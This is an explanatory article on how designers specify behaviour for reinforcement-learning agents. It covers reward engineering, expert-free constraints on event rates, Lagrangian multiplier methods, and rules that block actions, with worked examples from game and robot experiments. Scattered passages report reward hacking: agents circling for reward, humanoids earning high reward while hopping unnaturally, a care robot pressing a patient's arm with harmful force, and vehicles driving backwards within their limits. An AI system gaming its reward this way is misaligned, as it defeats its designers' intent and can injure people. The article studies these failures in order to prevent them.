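# Specifying behaviour in reinforcement learning with and without an expert in training

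## Ways to tell an agent how to behave, and when a person is needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error how to act. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

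The return is the total of the rewards over a run. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so the quantity that training raises, for a policy π, is

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, R is the reward function (the program or model that produces the reward), and E is the average over possible runs. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. The states, actions, reward function and probabilities of moving between states together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

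Supervised learning, the most widely used kind of machine learning, needs examples labelled with the right answer. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a person writing a reward function only needs to be able to rate answers, so an agent can become better than every human at a task, as happened in Go in 2016. However, the reward function doesn't tell the agent directly what to do, only what scores, and any behaviour its designers cared about but left out has no influence on training.

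*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) describes a navigation task, devised with game production in mind, in which a video game character has to reach a goal. The designer also wants it to look at a marker 90% of the time and stay off lava 99% of the time. Reaching the goal is easy to reward, and the paper's reward function gives a little for progress and more on arrival. The 90% target is harder because rewards are given at each step, while the percentage is measured over the whole run. The designer has to convert it into a penalty for each step the character spends looking elsewhere. The character ignores the marker if the penalty is too small and neglects the goal if it is too large, and designers mostly find the right size by trial and error.

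### The specification loop

A behavioural specification is whatever a designer supplies to separate wanted from forbidden behaviour, usually a reward function. Roy and colleagues divide the engineer's work on a reward function into four steps: describe the behaviour, write a reward function whose best policy would show that behaviour, train an agent, and check what the agent does. The check often reveals a problem, so the engineer changes the reward function and trains the agent again. Choosing the reward function's terms and weights in this way is called reward engineering.

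The loop would be shorter if training could be relied on, but current deep reinforcement learning algorithms carry no guarantee of finding the best policy. A character that wades through lava may be the product of a bad reward function, or of a good one on which training went wrong, and the engineer who watches it cannot easily tell which. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, puts the problem in one line. Given an instruction I, an environment E and a learning algorithm L, the designer looks for the reward function

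R* ∈ arg max S(L(E, R), I)

where L(E, R) is the policy that comes out of training and S is a score for how well its behaviour matches the instruction. Since L sits inside the formula, a reward function that suits one algorithm may not suit another. The score S also has to come from somewhere, and for a hand-made reward function it usually comes from the engineer's own eyes.

Language models have recently taken over parts of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods in which a model writes the reward function as code and revises it after seeing results. In one round on a simulated button-pressing task, a method called Eureka produced eight reward functions and trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. Later rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the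 reward functions are weighted sums and revision mainly adjusts the weights. This automation saves engineers time, but the training runs are still needed.

Checking matters because of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward function without doing what its designer wanted. For example, if the game character gets a small reward for each step towards the goal and no penalty for steps away from it, it can collect reward indefinitely by walking in circles. Roy cites a 1998 example of such circling and the standard remedy, potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell published a year later. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, so the extra reward doesn't depend on the route and circling gains nothing. The best policies under the original reward function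 remain the best, so shaping can't correct an original reward function that left out the lava.

Omissions of that sort are hard to foresee. A designer writes a reward function that works in the situations they imagine, but an agent exploring a large environment gets into others. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives new examples. Of 67 learned policies for simulated humanoids, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two raters, both co-authors of the paper, found all 9 unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the team also scripted two policies by hand, one hopping backwards and one rocking on the spot, and these earned about as much. Two raters make a small study, but the scripted policies show, without any ratings, that the reward function rewards the wrong behaviour. In another simulation, a care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even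 though at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Two divisions of the field

One approach is to let the designer specify how often certain events may occur. In Roy and colleagues' method, which is based on the constrained Markov decision process, the designer writes an indicator function for each requirement, which returns 1 when a named event occurs at a step and 0 otherwise, and sets a threshold for the event's frequency. For the game character, the thresholds would be at most 1% of steps for "on lava" and at most 10% for "not looking at the marker". The training algorithm then finds the weights. Roy and colleagues distinguish this from imitation learning, which defines the task using expert data, and from human-in-the-loop methods, in which a person guides the agent or stops it from making catastrophic errors. Their method requires neither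 demonstrations nor constant feedback.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in nearly the same terms in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They carry indicator functions and thresholds over to an algorithm for fine-tuning large language models, and test it first on a grid with lava and a draining battery, then on driving and mathematics. Girgis worked on both papers, so the second paper restates the contrast more than it provides an independent finding.

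The contrast suggests two kinds of method. Expert-in-the-loop methods learn the wanted behaviour from demonstrations, corrections or judgements that people give before or during training. Expert-free methods use none of these, and people instead write the specification before training.

In his thesis, Roy divides the field differently, into reward composition and reward modelling. In reward composition, a designer assembles the reward from several parts. These may be shaping terms, auxiliary tasks that help the network learn useful features (such as predicting depth in an image), or competing objectives. Constrained reinforcement learning handles competing objectives by making one the reward to maximise and turning the others into limits. In reward modelling, the algorithm learns the reward function from human supervision. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations and looks for a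 reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be the best possible. Preference-based learning uses people's comparisons of pieces of behaviour, and language-guided learning uses their descriptions of the task in words.

The two divisions agree on the central cases. Thresholds and hand-written rewards count as composition and need no expert, while demonstrations and comparisons are used to train reward models and require an expert in training. The divisions can differ on other cases because Roy's concerns where the reward number comes from, whereas the other concerns what people have to do. Behavioural cloning, for instance, trains a policy to copy recorded actions. It depends wholly on an expert and has no reward function, composed or modelled, so Roy treats it in his background chapter as an alternative to reinforcement learning. Some methods for competing objectives produce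 a range of finished policies and let the user pick one, which is composition with a human judgement at the end. A few methods fall on both sides of each division, as when people's preferences decide which of several machine-written reward functions is kept.

An older survey, in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), groups reward functions, demonstrations and specification languages as specifications that come from experts. Its other groups are specification revision and interactive learning. This classification treats writing a reward function and recording a demonstration as the same kind of job.

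### Experts on both sides of the line

A broader objection to the label "expert-free" is that reinforcement learning always has humans in the loop, as Taylor (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*. People identify the problem, formulate it as a decision process, make the choices that learning depends on, decide whether to deploy the result, and maintain it afterwards. The author of a constraint is an expert who works before training. Somebody at the game studio decided that 90% was the right figure for the marker, and somebody who knew the map wrote the test for lava.

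The objection is correct, so "expert-free" cannot be read literally. But the difference Roy and colleagues had in mind remains, because Taylor himself separates the decisions people must make around learning from the help they may give the learner. Advice, ratings and demonstrations are help of this optional kind. An agent can often do without them, though Taylor argues that it will usually learn more slowly.

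Whether a person is present during training doesn't separate the methods well either. A player can record fifty runs through the game, and an algorithm can learn from them later with nobody present. Some judgements can also be collected in advance. People usually compare clips of the agent as it learns, but Roy describes work from 2019 in which people ranked a fixed set of demonstrations and the reward model learned from those rankings entirely offline.

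An expert who is present throughout training does not have to be a person either. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a human overseer who watches an agent on a grid and blocks each move into lava. For the experiments, the overseer was replaced with a program written by someone who knew the task, because a real person would have had an enormous amount to do and would have slowed training down. The program blocks the same moves as the overseer would, but a person decided which moves to block before training began. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), the "expert" that guides the learner at every state is a controller that engineers tuned in advance, such as the feedback rule that holds an industrial process at a set level. RDA has a vision-language model rate images of the agent's behaviour where an engineer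 might otherwise have watched.

### What the person supplies, and when

Dividing methods into those with and without experts therefore mixes two separate questions, what the person supplies and when. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) comes close to separating them. It surveys 141 papers and sorts human feedback along nine dimensions. One of these is intent, which is whether the feedback evaluates what the agent did, instructs it, or describes what is wanted in general. The survey classes preferences as evaluation, demonstrations and corrections as instruction, and rules and constraints as description, so a written constraint is human feedback too. A homeowner who tells a robot that wooden surfaces always need a special cleaner is giving feedback in this sense, even if the robot has not touched a table yet.

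The most common ways to tell an agent how to behave are tests with thresholds, demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. A test with a threshold specifies which event to count and how often it may happen. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as a reference for good behaviour that does not depend on anything the agent has done. A correction is an improved version of a flawed stretch of the agent's behaviour, and a comparison identifies the better of two stretches. For the game character, a demonstration might be a recording of a skilled player, a correction might be a clip of the character crossing lava together with a path around it, and a comparison might be a tester's choice between two clips.

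When a person is needed depends partly on what they supply. Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback on behaviour that the person has observed from feedback on hypothetical behaviour. Corrections and comparisons normally require behaviour to look at, so a person can't give them until an agent, or at least a recording, exists. Rules and demonstrations can come first. This difference affects what the agent learns, because observed feedback concerns situations that the agent actually gets into, while a rule can cover a situation that it has never met and may never meet.

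| Family of methods | What the person supplies | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward function | Terms and weights | Before training, with revisions between runs |
| Constraints on event rates | A test for each event, and a threshold | Before training; between runs if a test proves wrong |
| Rules that block or end behaviour | A condition under which an action may not go ahead | Before training, as a program; during training, if a person watches |
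| Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | Usually before training |
| Learning from corrections | An improved version of what the agent did | During training or between runs |
| Learning from comparisons | A choice between two pieces of behaviour | Usually during training; before it, if the clips are recordings |
| Live ratings | A score for what the agent has just done | During training |
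| Language-guided learning | A description of the task, and often examples that tie words to behaviour | Mostly before training |
| Choice among trade-offs | A pick from several finished policies | After training |

The methods in the first three rows need no expert during training, unless a person does the blocking live. Methods in any row can require human work between runs, because someone looks at the trained agent and may decide to start again.

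### Cost, reliability and coverage

We can compare all of these families by the hours people put in, the computation training uses, and the number of times the loop has to run before the designer accepts the result. The hours also differ in how much expertise they require. In Taylor's example, only a pilot can demonstrate flying a plane, but a layperson can usefully approve or disapprove of a flight, or say which of two flights they prefer.

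Reliability is how closely the trained agent follows its specification, both during and after training. Following it after training is harder because of distribution shift, the difference between the situations the agent saw in training and those it meets later. For example, a character that touches lava on 1% of steps on the training map may touch it more often on a new map. Reward hacking is a separate failure in which the agent follows the specification literally but the specification was wrong, so how far a reliability figure can be trusted depends on the test used to measure it.

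Coverage is the range of wanted behaviours that a kind of specification can convey. A test for "on lava" is easy to write, but a test for "moves naturally" is not. The ratings in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* only partly support relying on human judgement where a test is hard to write. Its two raters agreed well on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but much less on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). They had little doubt about the humanoids, giving them the lowest score for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings. They were often unsure about robot arms, and a reward model trained on such ratings would learn that uncertainty too.

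## Constraints written as event rates

In reward engineering, each requirement becomes a fixed penalty. For the game character, Roy and colleagues wrote

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − w₁·I(not looking at marker) − w₂·I(in lava) − w₃·I(out of energy)

Here R is the reward for progress and arrival, and each I(…) equals 1 on a step where the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The energy term represents a third requirement. The character has an energy bar to recharge, which should run out on at most 1% of steps. The designer has to find the three weights.

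To see how hard that is, the team tried every combination of seven values for each weight, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. This took 7 training runs for the marker alone, 49 for the marker and lava, and 343 for all three requirements. In each run they trained one agent for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes, or complete attempts at the task.

With the marker alone, every penalty produced an agent that looked at it often enough, and many of these agents also navigated well. Lava is harder because it lies in the character's way. Only two of the 49 runs produced a policy that met both limits and performed well. One used penalties of 0.1 and 2, and the other used 0.25 and 1. The ratios between the penalties, twenty and four, are so different that they give a designer little to extrapolate from. None of the 343 runs with three limits produced a policy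 that met them all and reached the goal reliably.

Suitable weights may still exist. Neighbouring values on the grid were about a factor of two apart, so a good combination could lie between them. With only one agent trained per combination, some failures may also have been bad luck. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a cleverer search would help. But the grid grows sevenfold with each added requirement, so five requirements would take 16,807 runs.

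### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the requirements out of the reward function. It has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary decision process, plus cost functions C₁ to C_K, each with a threshold d₁ to d_K. The expected cost J_Cₖ(π) is the discounted total of cost k under policy π, calculated in the same way as the expected return J_R(π). A policy is feasible if it keeps every cost within its threshold, and the problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest return:

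maximise J_R(π) subject to J_Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for k = 1, …, K

Unlike a penalty, a limit stops mattering once the agent meets it. If a character spends 1% of its time in lava, a fixed penalty still gives it a reason to cut that to zero, even if the detour makes it late, whereas a 1% limit does not.

The best policy in a CMDP may also have to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary decision process always has a best policy that takes the same action in the same state. Suppose the character can take a short route, on which 5% of steps touch lava, or a long dry one. The best feasible policy takes the short route just often enough for 1% of all steps to touch lava. A fixed penalty can't reliably produce that mixture. Below a certain penalty the short route always scores better, and above it the long route does. At exactly that penalty, every mixture scores the same, so maximising reward doesn't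 single out the right one.

### The Lagrangian method

Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem into one that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. They combine the return and the constraints in a single function, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ₁(J_C₁(π) − d₁) − … − λ_K(J_C_K(π) − d_K)

Each λₖ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that may be zero or positive. To see why this helps, fix a policy and look for the multipliers that make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks limit k, the bracket for k is positive, and raising λₖ pushes L down without end. If the policy keeps every limit, no bracket is positive, so the smallest L comes from setting the multipliers to zero, which leaves J_R(π). The policy whose smallest L is highest is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return. In symbols, the problem becomes

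max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

Training moves toward this solution by alternating between two kinds of small step, a procedure that Roy and colleagues trace to 1958 work by Uzawa and others.

The policy update holds the multipliers fixed. The thresholds don't depend on the policy, so they drop out, and what remains is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

R(s, a) − λ₁C₁(s, a) − … − λ_K C_K(s, a)

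This has the same form as the hand-weighted reward function at the start of the section, so any standard algorithm can use it to improve the policy.

The multiplier update holds the policy fixed. The slope of L with respect to λₖ is −(J_Cₖ(π) − dₖ), and since the multipliers should make L smaller, they move the opposite way:

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + β(J_Cₖ(π) − dₖ))

where β is a step size. A multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it, and the max keeps it from going negative. The penalties are still there, but training now adjusts them during a single run, where the grid search needed a new run for every guess.

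With neural networks, the procedure has no general guarantee of reaching the solution, and the evidence for it is largely experimental. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes one alternative, Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 algorithm designed to keep the policy safe at every update. Roy and colleagues use the Lagrangian approach and cite several earlier studies in which it found good feasible policies by the end of training.

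### From thresholds to rates

A CMDP lets the designer choose any cost function, which makes the threshold hard to set. If the cost of lava were the heat the character absorbs, for example, few designers could say what discounted total is acceptable. Roy and colleagues cite Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), who first had to train an agent without constraints to find the range of its costs.

Indicator cost functions remove this step. Since such a cost can only be 1 or 0, its average at any step is the probability of the event at that step. The discounted total is then

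J_C(π) = p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + … + γᵀp_T

where pₜ is the probability of the event at step t. Dividing by Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ gives a weighted average of these probabilities. This is the chance of finding the event at a randomly chosen step, with earlier steps somewhat likelier to be chosen. The constraint J_C(π) ≤ d therefore means that the event's rate may not exceed d/Z.

The conversion matters because Z depends on the discount factor γ. With γ at 0.9 and long episodes, Z is close to 10, and a 1% limit on lava corresponds to a discounted cost of 0.1. With γ at 0.99, Z is close to 100 and the same limit corresponds to a cost of 1. The designer can write 1% in either case. During training, Roy and colleagues simplify further by measuring the rate as an unweighted average over a batch of recent steps.

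"Look at the marker 90% of the time" sets a minimum, while a CMDP cost has a maximum. The designer therefore reverses the test so that it returns 1 when the character is not looking at the marker, and limits this to at most 10% of steps.

Reversing a term in an ordinary reward function is riskier because it turns a penalty into a bonus. An agent that receives a bonus at every step may delay finishing to collect more, and one that receives a penalty at every step may try to end the episode early. With indicator costs, the designer can require or forbid an event without switching between bonuses and penalties.

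However, the limit applies to the average over a batch. A character that spends half of one episode in lava and avoids it for the next 49 episodes of equal length also averages 1%.

### One update worked by hand

Suppose the lava limit is 1%, and the character stood in lava on 120 of the 2,000 steps in the latest batch, or 6%. It looked away from the marker on exactly 10% of steps, which is the limit, so the marker's multiplier doesn't change. Suppose also that the goal, lava and marker start with equal weights, and that the step size β is 20, which is large enough to make the changes easy to see.

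With plain multipliers, all three weights start at 1. The lava multiplier becomes

1 + 20 × (0.06 − 0.01) = 2

so in the next policy update, each step in lava costs twice as much. If the rate then falls to 3%, the multiplier still rises, to 2.4, because 3% is above the limit. It only starts to fall when the rate drops below 1%. At 0.5%, it goes down to 2.3.

The multiplier rises much faster than it falls because a lava rate can exceed a 1% limit by up to 99 percentage points but can be at most one point below it. Even a batch with no lava lowers the multiplier by only 0.2, so it takes five such batches to undo the first update. Strict limits can therefore keep the penalty high long after an agent has begun to comply.

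Roy and colleagues replace the plain multipliers with normalised ones. Training adjusts a parameter zₖ for each constraint, and a function called the softmax converts these parameters into weights that add up to 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The constant a₀ reserves a share for the main reward, whose weight λ₀ is what the constraints leave over. If a₀ and both z parameters start at 0, each of the three weights is 1/3. The update now acts on z, so the chain rule multiplies the gradient by λ(1 − λ), which is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.222. The lava parameter goes up by 20 × 0.222 × 0.05, or about 0.222. Its exponential is 1.249, and the new lava weight is 1.249/3.249, or 0.384.

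| | Goal | Lava | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multipliers, before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain multipliers, after | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Normalised multipliers, before | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Normalised multipliers, after | 0.308 | 0.384 | 0.308 |

The numbers in an actual run would differ because Roy and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step. But the example still shows how normalisation changes the method. The weights for the goal and the marker fell, although nothing about the goal or the marker had changed, because raising one constraint's weight now lowers the others. Girgis and colleagues use the same normalisation to fine-tune large models, where engineers commonly set such weights by hand, and they describe some of this competition between weights as unavoidable.

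### Multipliers that grow without limit

If the lava rate in the example stayed at 6% for 100 updates, the plain multiplier would reach 101, while the normalised one would still be below 1. Normalising helps because an agent can take a long time to discover some behaviours, and the multiplier keeps rising until it does. Large multipliers cause large policy changes at each update, and training can break down before the agent has learned to comply.

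Roy and colleagues demonstrated this with an impossible constraint, never touching the ground. They imposed it for 7.5 million steps, then replaced it with a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. With plain multipliers, the weight on the constraint grew throughout the impossible phase. The error of the critic, a network that predicts future rewards and costs, grew out of control, and the agent's performance collapsed. With normalised multipliers, both the weights and the critic's error stayed bounded. This extreme case was chosen for illustration, but a merely difficult constraint would affect the multipliers in the same way until the agent found a way to satisfy it.

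Designers can also write an impossible constraint by accident. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, Brodeur describes applying the method to vehicles during an internship at the games company Ubisoft, where Roy and Girgis had done their work. The vehicles had to drive at a target speed. A test for "not at exactly the target speed" would return 1 at every step, because no vehicle matches a speed exactly, and the weight on that constraint would dominate training. Brodeur instead wrote one test for driving above the target and another for driving below it. A vehicle is always doing one or the other, so the limits on how often each may happen must add up to at least 100%. Limits of 55% each would work, for instance, but they would also let a vehicle alternate between crawling and racing, because the tests don't measure how far the speed is from the target.

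Normalisation bounds the multipliers but doesn't stop them from oscillating. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain the oscillation using control engineering. A plain multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. In the worked example, the multiplier is still rising as the lava rate falls, so the penalty peaks just as the agent reaches the limit. The agent then becomes too cautious, the multiplier slowly falls, and the agent goes back into the lava. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, which responds to the size of the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. With these additions, they reported the best results to that date on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing constrained agents.

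Oscillation remains an active research problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller that includes the plain and PID updates as special cases, and tests it only in simulation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports frequent oscillation in off-policy Lagrangian methods, which reuse experience gathered by earlier versions of the policy. All three papers propose new methods, which gave the researchers a reason to stress the faults of the old one, but the diagnosis has held up over six years.

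It also applies to Roy and colleagues, who train with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that encourages some randomness in the agent's actions. In early trials, they updated the multipliers very often on large sets of samples, and the multipliers overshot. Many of the samples came from older policies, so the measured rate of lava contact was a poor guide to the penalty the current policy needed. In the smaller of their two environments, they compromised by updating the multipliers once every 2,000 steps, using only data from those steps. They also used a separate critic for the reward and for each constraint. A single critic for the weighted sum would have to relearn its predictions whenever a multiplier changed, whereas separate critics only have to follow changes in the agent's behaviour.

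### Agents that keep every limit and never reach the goal

Normalisation also makes the agent more likely to neglect the main task. The main reward gets only the weight left over from the constraints, which is very little while the agent is breaking several limits. The agent therefore learns to satisfy the constraints first, and the easiest way to do so may have nothing to do with the task. For example, a character that stands still on dry ground, faces the marker and recharges its battery breaks no limits.

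An agent that has settled into such a policy has difficulty leaving it. When it first tries to walk towards the goal, it crosses unfamiliar ground, touches some lava and loses sight of the marker, so it breaks limits and the multipliers rise again. Between the motionless policy and the policies that keep every limit and reach the goal, there may be others that do neither. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same kind of trap in constrained reinforcement learning more generally, where training ends at a policy that meets the constraints but earns little reward.

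Roy and colleagues' first remedy is to make success a constraint as well. They define an indicator for reaching the goal and require a minimum success rate, such as 99% of episodes. An agent that stands still now violates this constraint, and the multiplier for success rises until the agent reaches the goal often enough. The designer needs a test for success, but many tasks already have a clear one.

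A success constraint alone can be slow, because its signal is sparse. An agent that has never reached the goal gets the same result from every attempt and learns nothing about which attempts came closer. The main reward function does contain that information, since it pays a little for each bit of progress, but its weight is still close to zero. Roy and colleagues therefore let the main reward borrow the success constraint's weight, an arrangement they call a bootstrap constraint. If λ_S is the multiplier for success, the main reward gets the weight

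max(λ₀, λ_S)

Suppose the other constraints have reduced λ₀ to 0.02 while repeated failure has raised λ_S to 0.25. The reward for progress then has a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.02. When the character starts reaching the goal often enough, λ_S falls. If the character also stays within the other limits, their multipliers fall too, λ₀ rises, and training goes back to maximising the reward.

The bootstrap constraint temporarily loosens the other constraints during training without changing the final policy's requirements. Roy and colleagues contrast it with a method by Calian and colleagues, in which a constraint becomes soft if the agent can't meet it within a certain time. The success threshold also gives the designer some control over priorities. A demanding threshold puts success ahead of the other constraints, while a lax one only helps the agent start learning.

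*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) takes the idea further and defines robot tasks entirely by constraints, with no main reward. The purpose is still to have the weights among objectives set during training instead of by an engineer.

### Tests in two game environments

Roy and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. Arena is a small map with a goal tile, a marker and lava. OpenWorld is much larger and closer to a commercial game, with multi-storey buildings, mountains, tunnels and 50 jump-pads that throw the character into the air.

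| Event | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | at least 99% | at least 80% |
| Not looking at the marker | at most 10% | at most 10% |
| Being off the ground | at most 40% | at most 40% |
| Standing in lava | at most 1% | at most 0.1% |
| Running out of energy | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Exceeding the speed limit | at most 1% | not used |

The Arena agent observes 53 numbers at each step. These include its position and surroundings, how often each event has occurred in the current episode, and how much time is left. The event counts and remaining time let the policy act differently depending on how much of its lava allowance it has used, which it could not do from its position and surroundings alone.

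The team first imposed the Arena constraints one at a time, training each agent for 3 million steps and using five random seeds per experiment. The agents learned the task and satisfied the constraint in every case. Some constraints, such as the limit on jumping, hardly slowed the agents down, but avoiding lava made navigation much harder to learn.

They then imposed all five constraints at once and trained for 10 million steps, again with five seeds, comparing four versions:

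- An agent with no constraints quickly learned to reach the goal and satisfied none of the designer's requirements.
- With five constraints and normalised multipliers, the agent found a feasible policy but failed at the task entirely.
- With a success constraint added, the agent ended up keeping all the limits and reaching the goal.
- With success as a bootstrap constraint, it did the same and learned the task much faster.

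The second version's failure matters most for judging the method, because it shows that automatic weighting could handle any of the five constraints alone but not all five together until the designers added a sixth that described success. Designers still have to think about how requirements interact, though far less than if they had to search for five weights. The bootstrap version also worked with a different learning algorithm, TD3, so the result doesn't depend on SAC.

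Every 20,000 steps during training, the team tested each agent on ten episodes, or 50 across the five seeds. One failure in 50 lowers the success rate to 98%, so a single check was too coarse to distinguish an agent that just met the 99% target from one that just missed it. The event rates were more precise because each episode contains many steps.

In OpenWorld, the team trained an agent with four constraints and the bootstrap constraint for up to 50 million steps. The agent learned to complete the task and respect the constraints, including a lava limit ten times stricter than in Arena. The required success rate was 80%, compared with 99% in Arena, so the result does not show that the method would reach 99% in a world of that size.

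Roy and colleagues wrote on Ubisoft's technology blog in August 2022 that the method carried over to OpenWorld with no change to its Lagrangian settings, but the conference paper lists different settings for Arena and OpenWorld. The learning rate for the multipliers fell from 0.03 in Arena to 0.00005 in OpenWorld, the batch used to measure event rates grew from 2,000 steps to 5,000, and the interval between multiplier updates fell from 2,000 steps to one. A designer using the method can specify the thresholds directly, but an engineer may still have to tune how training enforces them.

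### What the method was compared with

Roy and colleagues compared constraints only with reward engineering. The search over three weights used about a billion environment steps (343 runs of 3 million) and found no acceptable policy, while one constrained run of 10 million steps satisfied the same three requirements and two more. This comparison is somewhat uneven because each agent in the search trained for less than a third as many steps as the constrained agent, and some might have improved with more training. The single-constraint experiments are fairer because both kinds of agent trained for 3 million steps, but the marker requirement in those experiments was so easy that every fixed penalty satisfied it too.

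They did not test their case against human supervision experimentally. They prefer thresholds and event tests to expert demonstrations and constant human feedback for using what designers know, and they describe natural-language instructions as ambiguous and open to reward hacking. They trained no agent from demonstrations or feedback on either map, and they did not measure how long a designer needs to write five tests or a player to record fifty runs. In his thesis, Roy adds that demonstrations can be expensive to collect and rarely cover every situation of interest. These concerns are reasonable, but his experiments with constraints don't show how much they matter for a task like this one.

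Roy is more cautious about the method in his thesis, where he grants that some behaviours may not fit an indicator function and that training takes longer because the weights have to adapt along with the policy. He thinks designers recover this time by redesigning the reward function less often, and he recommends constraints as the default way to specify rewards. His view that designers recover the time is based on experience, as neither the thesis nor the paper includes a count of redesigns.

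Brodeur's vehicle project offers a little evidence on this point. One conventional reward function he saw at Ubisoft was almost 400 lines long. He estimated that adjusting such a function could take days or even weeks, because a single training run could need more than a dozen hours to produce meaningful results. His constrained version began with three tests, one for staying on the path and two for speed. A few hours into training, the vehicles were turning round and driving the wrong way. This broke none of the limits, because the path test measured only a vehicle's sideways distance from the path, not its direction. Brodeur added a fourth test, for progress along the path, and after about 20 hours of training the vehicles drove as intended. Vehicles that started facing backwards also turned round, although no test required it.

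So the project still went through the specification loop, with one redesign after an unwanted result. The redesign was easier than with a weighted sum, because Brodeur could see which requirement was missing and add it without rebalancing the others. But automatic weighting could not have supplied the missing test, and the vehicles' first policy was ordinary reward hacking.

All of these results concern the policy at the end of training. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* distinguishes safe convergence, where only the final policy has to satisfy the constraints, from safe exploration, where the agent has to satisfy them throughout training. Most earlier work on CMDPs aimed at safe exploration, while Roy and colleagues use CMDPs to specify the final behaviour. Their agent learns from violations, since a multiplier can't rise until the agent has broken the limit. A game character can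 spend a million steps in lava without harming anyone, but a robot or a vehicle on a real road can't learn that way.

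## Rules that block, end or verify behaviour

Limits on event rates allow some violations during and after training. Engineers sometimes need to rule out a particular sequence of actions, stop a dangerous action before it happens, or know how a trained network will respond to untested inputs. Several expert-free methods meet these needs, but most require extra work before training, such as modelling the environment or writing rules in a formal language.

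### Scenarios that forbid sequences of actions

Scenario-based programming builds software from small programs, called scenarios, that run side by side. Each scenario describes one thing the system should or shouldn't do. At every step, each scenario lists the events it requests, waits for and blocks. The system then triggers an event that at least one scenario requests and none blocks. In a controller for a water tank, for example, one scenario requests three doses of hot water whenever the level is low, and another requests three doses of cold. A third keeps the temperature steady by blocking a second hot dose until a cold one has gone in, and vice versa. An engineer can add this third scenario without changing the other two.

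Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, applied the idea to the Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without a map. Its network receives seven distance readings from a laser scanner, plus the distance and direction of the target, and chooses between driving forward, turning left and turning right. The reward function paid for progress and arrival and penalised collisions. Some agents trained on it reached the target in about 95% of attempts, but even successful agents could waste time and energy on pointless turns. The team wrote a rule against each of the three habits they had seen:

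- After a turn in one direction, block turns in the other direction until the robot drives forward.
- Block further turns in the same direction once the robot has turned more than 180°. The robot turns 30° at a time, so the scenario counts turns, with a limit of seven.
- Block all turns while the target is straight ahead and the path is clear.

The first rule takes about fifteen lines of Python, which record the robot's last turn and block the opposite one.

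During training, the robot still carries out an action that a rule blocks, whereas in ordinary scenario-based software a blocked event can't happen. The indicator cost for that rule is then 1 for the step. The designer sets a threshold for each rule, and a Lagrangian method adjusts the weights. To keep the robot from neglecting its main task, Corsi and colleagues reserve at least half of the total weight for the reward. They also keep the multipliers at zero until the robot has succeeded in more than 60 of its last 100 episodes. Roy and colleagues dealt with the same problem by adding a constraint on success.

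The team trained each version with more than 100 random seeds. With all three rules, the average success rate rose from about 87% to about 95%. The unwanted behaviours, which had occurred about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode, almost disappeared. Standard Lagrangian training, without the team's changes, also reduced violations but didn't reach a high success rate. The trained networks behaved similarly on a physical Turtlebot, though the paper gives no figures for those runs.

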